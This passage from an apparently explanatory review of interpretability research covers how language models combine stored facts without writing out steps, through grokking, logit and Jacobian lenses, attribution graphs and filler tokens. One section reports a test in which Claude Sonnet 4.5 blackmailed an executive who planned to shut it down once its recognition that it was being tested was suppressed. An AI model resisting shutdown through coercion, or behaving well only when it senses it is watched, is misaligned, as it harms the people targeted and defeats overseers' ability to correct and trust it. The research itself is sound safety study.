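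The model failed almost completely at inverse search, which requires naming a person from their attributes. Even when given all six attributes, it almost never produced the right first name unless the biographies had placed some attributes before the name. This is the Reversal Curse in a setting where the experimenters know the order of every fact in pretraining.

### Training far past memorisation

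Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained for much longer and mixed combined facts into the data from the start. Their world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle", written in abstract tokens. They set aside 5% of these 40,000 facts, which the model saw only as single statements. Call these the isolated facts. The other 95%, the practised facts, also appeared inside two-hop examples such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". (The usual terms are "out-of-distribution" and "in-distribution".)

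An eight-layer transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts was at most 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and this accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. Given the size of the dataset, the training involved more than a thousand passes over the same examples. Developers of large models rarely repeat their text so often, although a well-known fact recurs in many different wordings.

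Grokking was faster when the ratio of two-hop examples to single practised facts was higher. The run above used a ratio of 7.2. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. That ratio is extreme, however, because each practised fact can lead into only about 19 others, so the training set contained roughly 95% of all possible combinations. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio did not change the pattern. Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

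Wang and colleagues explain the effect by how much the network has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, the data contain 273,600 two-hop examples, so memorising everything means storing 313,600 items. A network that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network learns to memorise first, but weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, eventually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier. Raising the ratio increases the storage needed for memorising relative to looking facts up, but enlarging the dataset at the same ratio does not.

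### Two copies of each fact

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching (copying internal states between runs, as Liang and Pan did) to find out how the trained network combined facts. The input has three tokens, here "Barack", "wife" and "born". By layer 5, the vector at "wife" represents Michelle, while the vector at "born" still represents the second relation. The remaining three layers combine the two to retrieve her birth year, 1964.

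Before grokking, the logit lens already showed Michelle at "wife", but replacing that vector had very little effect on the answer. This effect grew strongly during grokking. Apparently the network had been recalling whole two-hop examples and only gradually built the second lookup in its upper layers.

That lookup needs its own copy of the fact, and training puts a copy in the upper layers only if the fact appears as the second step of some example, which an isolated fact never does. The model could state the isolated facts when asked directly, but its accuracy on questions that combined two of them was still zero after two million training steps.

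Wang and colleagues got a different result for comparison. They gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and asked which of two entities was younger. Training again had to continue far past memorisation, but the model then also compared entities correctly when it had seen their values only as single statements. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network does both in its lower layers, one at each entity's name, and compares the results in its upper layers. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact, which it also has for facts seen only as single statements. Greenblatt's results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern, since the model could usually add two recalled numbers but rarely use the sum for another lookup.

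Wang and colleagues' small network succeeded at comparison, while Allen-Zhu and Li's model scored near chance when judging which of two subjects was luckier. Allen-Zhu and Li taught the facts first and then fine-tuned a small correction to the weights. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights on facts and comparisons together, for longer, and their attributes had 20 possible values instead of 100. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither study tests them separately.

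In a harder version of the task, the training data left out the values of some entities and only compared them with entities whose values it gave. The small transformer still correctly answered 99.3% of questions that compared two entities with missing values, and it had worked out most of those values during training. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, received the thousands of facts in their prompts and scored at most 37.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. As with the hidden cities, training on the facts worked better than putting them in the prompt.

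### What the last stage of generalisation needs

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in pairs. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same data and network but tested every arrangement. Its model first memorised the training examples, then went through two more stages.

| First fact | Second fact | When the model learns to combine them |
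|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Second stage |
| Isolated | Practised | Third stage, after much more training |
| Practised | Isolated | Never |
| Isolated | Isolated | Never |

The third stage depends on the mix of training data. It appeared when 80% or more of the single facts were practised, but not when the share was 50% or 30%. It also did not appear when Ye and colleagues included the practised facts only inside two-hop examples and not as single statements. The second stage still appeared without those statements, but later.

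The order of the tokens helps explain this. The vector at "wife" cannot depend on "born", which comes later, so it is the same whether the model is reading a single fact or a two-hop question. Learning single facts therefore shapes the vector that the second lookup uses. Early in training, the vectors for Michelle differed depending on which fact led to her. The vectors from practised facts gradually moved close together. Those from isolated facts joined them later, and accuracy on isolated first facts rose as they did. If there are too few practised facts, the vectors from isolated facts never join the others.

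Nothing similar helps with the second fact. Ye and colleagues removed some practised facts from the second position but kept them in the data as single statements and as first steps. The model failed on two-hop questions that needed those facts second, while its other answers were no less accurate. The more often a fact appeared in second position, the earlier the model could use it there. When a question needed three lookups in a row, the model could use an isolated fact only for the first.

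Their measurements also give a reason not to treat a readable internal state as evidence of reasoning. During the memorisation stage, the logit lens identified the bridge entity of practised facts in 92.1% of cases, although the model could not yet answer new two-hop questions.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern and examined what the upper layers learn from single facts. In a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only need to turn it into an output. A linear map reproduced this step almost perfectly but did much worse on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to find something new. Training the upper layers on isolated facts supplied as internal states instead of tokens improved accuracy on the arrangements that had failed.

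Sharing weights between layers achieves the same without extra training data. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that the network could use one stored copy of a fact for either lookup. The network could then also combine isolated facts, though in Wang and colleagues' run it learned to do this much later than it learned to combine practised ones. The total depth stays the same, so the improvement comes from access to the stored facts.

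### Valid and false inferences from one mechanism

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied a simpler inference. Suppose a model learns that several people live in Paris and that some of them speak French. It could reasonably infer that Raul, who also lives in Paris, speaks French. If the training data had instead said that those people program in Java, the same step would lead the model to conclude, without good reason, that Raul does too.

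They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on such data about invented people. Each of five facts was paired with one implication. The models saw the facts for everyone but the implications for only 20% of people, and were tested on the implications for the rest. The score is the average position of the intended answer in the model's ranking of ten candidates, where 0 is the top.

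| Fact and implication | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

A random ranking would average 4.5, and a model that had learned only the type of answer, such as a colour, would average 2. Some of the arbitrary pairings therefore had little or no effect, but others carried over strongly to new people. Huang and colleagues attribute the better result for real languages to knowledge from pretraining. As few as four examples per pairing could be enough.

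The theory concerns a one-layer network with only attention. An attention head multiplies a vector by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. Replacing the two with a single matrix does not change what the network can compute, but it changes what the network learns in training. Both versions fitted the training data, but only the one with two matrices extended the implication to new people.

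A toy example shows why. Let each number be the strength of the link between a person and an answer:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data do not determine x. With a single matrix, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squares, here 3 + x², which gives x = 0 and no link between Raul and French. With two matrices, it tends towards the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that favours repeated patterns. For x up to 1, the norm of this table is

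√((1 − x)² + 4)

and beyond that it rises again. The minimum is at x = 1, where Raul's row copies Alice's.

The calculation uses only which items occur together, so it stays the same if "French" becomes "Java". Huang and colleagues prove that in their model the correct implication always scores above the alternatives if at least one person in each group has both the fact and the implication. The proof assumes fixed attention weights and covers only direct associations, so it has little bearing on chains of lookups. They leave networks with several layers to future work. People who question the word "reasoning" can cite this result as an example of an apparent deduction that requires only a shared pattern.

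### Checks in pretrained models

Huang and colleagues' experiment is the most direct of these checks, because it used pretrained models and controlled what they learned in fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on about 5,000 people with Wikipedia biographies, whose birth dates it could state 99% of the time. Without a chain of thought, it compared two people's birth dates correctly 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

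They concluded that scaling might not remove these weaknesses. Greenblatt's results for newer models are evidence against this for simple operations on recalled facts. Those results do not contradict the controlled experiment, because a large model's training data may include a lot of practice at such operations.

The evidence for the stages and the two-copy circuit comes mainly from small networks. Ye and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on their symbolic data and saw all three stages, but accuracy in the third fluctuated widely. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large language models. They also suggest that real text resembles their data, with most facts richly connected and few isolated, but did not measure this. The results of Balesni and colleagues with invented facts fit the pattern.

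Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tested whether small experiments can predict the behaviour of larger models. In earlier experiments, networks with fewer than 100 million parameters did better on artificial tasks when given an added layer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. In ordinary pretraining at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, transformers with this layer beat matched ones without it in all eight comparisons. This supports using small experiments to compare network designs, but not necessarily to predict how a model will combine stored facts. The larger models did very poorly on two-hop questions about facts in the prompt, so Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining, so that a model's internal states adapt to reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge.

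## What internal states show about unwritten steps

Researchers can read a model's internal states while it answers, and change those states to see how the answer changes. In small networks trained on artificial facts, researchers have used these methods to find a circuit that identifies the bridge entity in the lower layers and uses it in the upper ones. Large models are harder to study because they learned from ordinary text, which gives them many ways to reach the same answer. Still, several studies have found intermediate steps that large models never wrote down, and some of these studies have shown that the answer depended on those steps.

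### Three methods applied to one prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The logit lens applies the network's final step to a vector h from a middle layer:

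lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W and softmax turn it into a probability for each token. If "Texas" ranks near the top at the position of "Dallas", the vector probably contains information about the state Dallas is in. The method relies on middle layers representing concepts roughly as the last layer does, and early layers often don't.

Activation patching needs a second prompt, such as the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The experimenter records the vector at "Oakland" in one layer, then reruns the first prompt, replacing the vector at "Dallas" in the same layer with the recorded one. If the model now answers "Sacramento", the vector at that position affects the answer. But the copied vector contains everything the model has computed about Oakland, perhaps including a direct link to Sacramento. To test whether the model uses the state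 as an intermediate step, the experimenter has to replace only the part of the vector that represents the state.

Attribution graphs separate such parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for the feed-forward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement has 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output, then removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph describes the replacement, not the original model, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the original.

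### A readable value may have no effect

Finding "Texas" in an internal state does not show that the model uses it to get to Austin. Texas often comes up soon after Dallas in ordinary text, so the network may only be predicting that word. In the small networks of Ye and colleagues, the bridge entity was readable before the networks could combine facts in new ways. Failing to find a value is also weak evidence that it is absent, because the model may represent it in a form the lens cannot read.

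Changing a value and observing the answer is a better test, but the change may be much larger than any that occurs naturally. The network may also have a second route that hides the effect of blocking the first.

### Separate evidence for each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each of the two hops separately in Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the first hop goes from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, who is the bridge entity, and the second goes from him to his mother, Lula.

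For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the song title and measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They checked whether it was higher than in a prompt with a different song, such as "Thriller", or a different relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". For the second hop, they moved the internal state x slightly in the direction that most increases this recall of the singer:

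x′ = x + α × (gradient of the recall score at x)

They then checked whether a very small α made the model's predictions more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the percentage of prompts with the expected effect, in the layer where it was most frequent.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71 | 72 | 78 | 50 |
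| First hop, compared with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 | 50 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 | 50 |

Evidence for the first hop became clearer in larger models, but evidence for the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the compositionality gap had not shrunk as models grew.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, both effects occurred together in up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects with the same separate rates would coincide in about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of prompts, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. All these tests also count only the direction of an effect, so a tiny increase in recall counts as much as a large one. They don't show how often the model reached its answer through the bridge entity.

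The averages hide large differences between question types. With the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed both effects in more than 64% of prompts, which corresponds to 80% for each hop. Questions that identified a country by its national anthem or president were among the clearest cases. This agrees with the later finding that models combine facts much more often when the bridge is a country than when it is a year.

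### When the first lookup finishes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined where in the network each lookup happens. They tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" and removed those that a model could still answer without the song or without the word "performer". They then compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong although it could give both facts separately.

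They used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. Patchscopes inserts an internal state into a new prompt that contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the inserted state represents. Patchscopes can recover names that span several tokens, and it works in earlier layers than the logit lens.

On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the answer to the first hop (such as John Lennon) became readable at the end of the words that point to it (such as "Imagine") around layer 9 of 32 on average. The final answer became readable at the last token around layer 13 or 14. Yang and colleagues found the strongest sign of the first hop much later, in layer 31 of another 32-layer model, but that probably reflects the logit lens's weakness in early layers.

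When Llama 3 8B gave a wrong answer, the bridge entity was readable just as often, in 46% of cases, but only from about layer 12. This suggests the model identified Lennon too late for the remaining layers to look up his spouse. But the bridge appeared later on average in wrong answers in only four of the six models, and it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the network continue. They call this back-patching. It gives the network more layers to process the state without adding information from outside the run. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that back-patching could correct.

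| Model | Copied at the end of the first hop | Copied at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 62 |

These figures are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve. A wrong answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right one, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. An 80-layer model has 3,160, which may partly explain Llama 3 70B's higher scores. Nobody would know in advance which pair to use, so Biran and colleagues do not propose back-patching as a practical method.

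Still, the result shows that many failures were not due to missing knowledge, since the network could use its own intermediate state once that state passed through earlier layers again. The second pass may have helped because the second fact was available only in the earlier layers, or because the model needed more steps. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A written chain of thought gives the model both another pass through the earlier layers and more steps.

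### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the Dallas example, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to features that make the model write "Austin". The word "capital" contributed through separate features that favour the name of a capital. The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed this two-step path.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that lead the model to name a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" left "Texas" largely intact, and the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

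They then replaced the features for Texas with the features for California from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although "Dallas" was still in the prompt. A direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this, so the features for the state must be able to determine the answer. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some required much stronger changes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

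The experiment shows that reasoning and memorisation can occur together, although they are usually treated as alternatives. In the same forward pass, a model can follow one route that uses two lookups and another that uses a shortcut, and both routes can favour the same answer. A correct answer that a shortcut could have produced may therefore still involve reasoning.

This is strong evidence about one prompt, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. The graphs also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model moved information from one position to another.

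### Two parallel paths to a sum

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95. Running the paths in parallel takes fewer layers than the method taught in schools, which handles the digits in order.

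When a user asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned from human text how to explain addition, and had separately learned a way to do it. Asking a model for its steps after it answers immediately is therefore a poor way to find out what it computed.

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one example, the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The prompt doesn't give the year the journal began, so the model has to supply it from its weights. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

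The model can also use a sum in another operation. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but other features indicate that the calculation is unfinished. The model then multiplies 9 by 3 and writes "27".

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a first line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed words earlier in the line to end with a different rhyme.

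They then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the rabbit poem, the change affected the final word only when it was made at the line break.

The model writes the second line over many forward passes, so this unwritten choice lasts longer than a single pass. Later passes can access the choice by attending to the internal vectors at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the researchers may have failed to detect the plan with the features they had.

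### Longer chains and layer-order inversion

The two-hop results suggest that the model finds the bridge entity in one layer and the answer in a later one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this order holds for longer chains, using questions with up to four lookups. The researchers applied Patchscopes to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B. For questions that the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable. The researchers looked for the first bridge entity at the subject of the question and for the answer at the last token.

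| Lookups | Llama 3, first bridge | Llama 3, answer | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-lookup questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They did not find it in two-lookup questions, and it became more common as the number of lookups grew. With three lookups, the answer became readable after the first bridge entity but before the second in both Llama 3 and GPT-J. GPT-J's averages for four lookups did not show the inversion, but the model answered only 42 of those questions correctly.

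They propose that early layers recall many loosely related items at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. They compare the early recall to intuition. To test its influence, they added noise to the subject of a question, took the disturbed state from one position and layer, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. How far the probability of the right answer fell indicated how much that state mattered. Early recall at the end of the question had more influence in the weaker model and in questions with more lookups.

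An early answer could be a good guess, because a question that ends by asking for a language or a continent has few plausible answers, and the model could activate one of them before it has identified the right person or place. Liu and colleagues required the models to know every fact in a chain, but this does not rule out shortcuts. Patchscopes can also produce misleading matches in early layers, although the inversion for Llama 3's four-lookup questions remained after the researchers filtered them out.

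The result is therefore evidence against a strict sequence, but not against the use of intermediate steps. The Dallas graph already contained a faster route alongside the two-step path. That route may matter more on longer questions, where a strict sequence needs more layers.

### Facts that can support a further inference

A model can store a fact without being able to use it in an inference. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes the other components that inference requires. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and someone asks which language people speak in his city. Some components store the new fact, others must send them a suitable query, and a third group must turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

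They argue that the model learns the components for querying and processing in pretraining, when it trains on consequences of facts it has already learned. If the fact is in the weights, training on a consequence can strengthen a route from one to the other. If the consequence comes first, the network has nothing to connect it to and can only memorise it. Their experiments on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters confirmed that the order matters. This fits the finding of Balesni and colleagues that models could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining.

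How a model stores its existing knowledge also matters. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert facts, which the model can only recall. In one test, a model learns to associate Paris with the word "crab", and the researchers check whether it gives the same answer for Munich. To do so, it must use something it already knows about both cities.

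Researchers could predict this generalisation better from whether a simple linear map could read a fact from the model's internal states before fine-tuning than from the model's ability to recall the fact. The relationship remained after they controlled for recall, the number of facts of that kind and how common the subjects were. A model that correctly answers a direct question about a fact may therefore still be unable to use that fact as a step in an unwritten inference.

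### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a lens for layers in which the logit lens is unreliable. They calculate how a small change to the state in one layer would alter the network's final state, both at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian records these effects. They average it over many positions in a thousand prompts to obtain one matrix J for each layer:

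J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

If J leaves h unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. Averaging over many contexts shows which words a state tends to make the model write, whether immediately or later, while a single prompt would mostly show how the model is using a concept in that prompt. The averaged lens can therefore find a concept that the model could put into words but doesn't.

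Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer, which the researchers call its J-lens vector. Usually only about 25 of these vectors are strongly active at a position, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the internal states. The researchers compare them to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes can use the same information. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

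Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens detected "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test its effect, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's strengths along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

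Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the vector for the intermediate item produced the answer that fits the new item in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, as expected if the model first finds the animal and then its number of legs. This suggests that the swaps don't work merely because the "spider" vector contains some of the answer "8".

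The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate item without the lens and divided it into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only about 10% to 15% of the variation in the representation, but on 90 prompts, swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the swap from changing the relevant J-lens vectors. Most of the information about an intermediate item therefore seems to have little effect on the next step.

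A calculation with two unwritten results gives better evidence that a model works through steps in sequence than most factual questions do, because early guesses are less likely to be right. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answered 49. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the network. The second, 42, followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the values affected the calculation at these depths. However, all three began to rise in the ranking at about the same depth, so the steps were not completely separate.

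### Abilities that depend on the J-lens vectors

J-lens vectors affect only some of the tasks in which they appear. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was clear but never named. When they swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage and answered "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence did not indicate whether the model was using it.

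In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length. It broke the lines at roughly the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer. The model evidently tracks the length in a form that the lens cannot detect, and converts it to a number when asked for the count.

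To measure how much the model relies on these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest at every position across a range of layers. They exempted vectors for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would affect its intermediate steps and not just block the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The model could still judge grammar and sentiment, find an answer in a passage and do well on multiple-choice exams.

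Scores on seven other tasks fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. These tasks included analogies, translation, summaries and decoding a simple cipher. They also included TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, although the researchers count one-step recall among the tasks that can run without these vectors. The boundary between the two kinds of task is therefore less clear than the researchers' general description suggests. It may depend partly on whether the model has to produce an answer or only recognise one.

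School mathematics problems provide the most direct comparison between immediate answers and a chain of thought. Removing the J-lens vectors hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. The written results apparently served some of the functions that the J-lens vectors serve in an immediate answer.

The J-lens can miss some of a model's unwritten steps. Each J-lens vector represents a single token, so the lens can miss concepts that take several words, and it finds little that is interpretable in the first third of the network. Swaps were reliable for countries but much less so for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

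### Unwritten recognition of a test

The lens can also help with Berglund and colleagues' concern that a model might behave well only because it recognises a safety test. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

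When the researchers removed the vectors for words that suggest a test, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. A monitor could often have found this recognition in the model's written reasoning too. The lens is more useful when the model doesn't write down what it has recognised, but it can only detect thoughts in a form it can read.

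A model can also carry out unwritten steps while writing about something else. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens detected "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". The copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation. The model could represent two concepts at once, but it had difficulty with multi-step calculations while thinking about something else.

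## Computation over tokens that carry no content

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting because a transformer computes internal vectors at every position, whatever word is there. Filler tokens are an extreme case because they have no meaningful content. In a typical test, an experimenter puts a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100 between a question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any of them. It didn't help most models tested in 2023, but several recent models answer more questions correctly with it.

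### What a dot adds

Suppose a question has 30 tokens. A model that answers immediately has 30 vectors in each layer before it produces its first token. Adding a hundred dots after the question raises that number to 130. The vectors at the dots start out the same for every question, but as they pass through the layers, they can take in information about the question and store a recalled fact or part of a calculation. The model can then use this at the position where it produces the answer.

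Filler dots should help most when a model can split a problem into parts and work on them in parallel. Dots do not add layers, and even dots the model writes itself do not carry results back to the first layer, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed.

In a task of this kind from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), the model receives a list of numbers and has to say whether any three add up to zero, adding each digit separately without carrying. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10 + 73 gives 83 and 83 + 27 gives 00. At one filler dot, the model can attend to 10 and 73 and compute 83, while it computes the other five pair sums at other dots. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third number cancels the sum, and at the answer position it then checks whether any dot found a match. A list of twelve numbers has 66 pairs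 and 220 triples, so this method needs far fewer dots than one per triple.

### Early failures and special training

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more tokens to compute over. They replaced the written reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had produced for the question, and found no gain in accuracy. Sachan (2023) reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in a forum post, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*. In the same post, GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others, an early sign that the result might not hold for larger models.

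Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on their task and showed that the architecture can benefit from dots. With twelve numbers, models with dots were right 100% of the time, while models without them reached only 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. With six numbers, both kinds of model learned the task.

In the runs where models learned to use the dots, half the training examples had a written list of all the pair sums in place of the dots. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen numbers, no better than models without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written reasoning in which each step depended on earlier results, as is usual in human reasoning. This did not teach the models to use the dots in eight of nine runs. They concluded that language models would start to benefit from filler if ordinary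 text contained enough problems that split into parallel parts, with suitable demonstrations.

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added the extra positions during pretraining instead. They inserted a special "pause" token at random places in the training text, at a rate of 10% of the sequence length, and left predictions of the pauses out of the loss. In fine-tuning and testing, they put 10 or 50 pauses after each question. A model with a billion parameters did better than one trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on questions about a passage, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on school mathematics, where the steps usually depend on one another.

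When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only during fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and less frequent, and performance on mathematics got worse. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to use fixed blocks of filler tokens as a workspace.

### Gains without special training

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that in Greenblatt's tests of recent commercial models, adding a count to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, without any training aimed at filler. This is surprising because the three lookups must be done in sequence, and extra positions should help serial tasks less than parallel ones.

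Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models using a count from 1 to 100 as filler. With the count, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B didn't improve on either task.

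The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues report, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its outputs despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those outputs, which may have left mostly easy problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent such reasoning by writing the start of the answer themselves, and this lowered its accuracy with filler from 67.4% to 57.0%.

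The choice of filler also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. For Qwen3-235B, the sequences that were most harmful with no worked examples in the prompt were among the most helpful with ten. Lists of animal names lowered the larger Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on products from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

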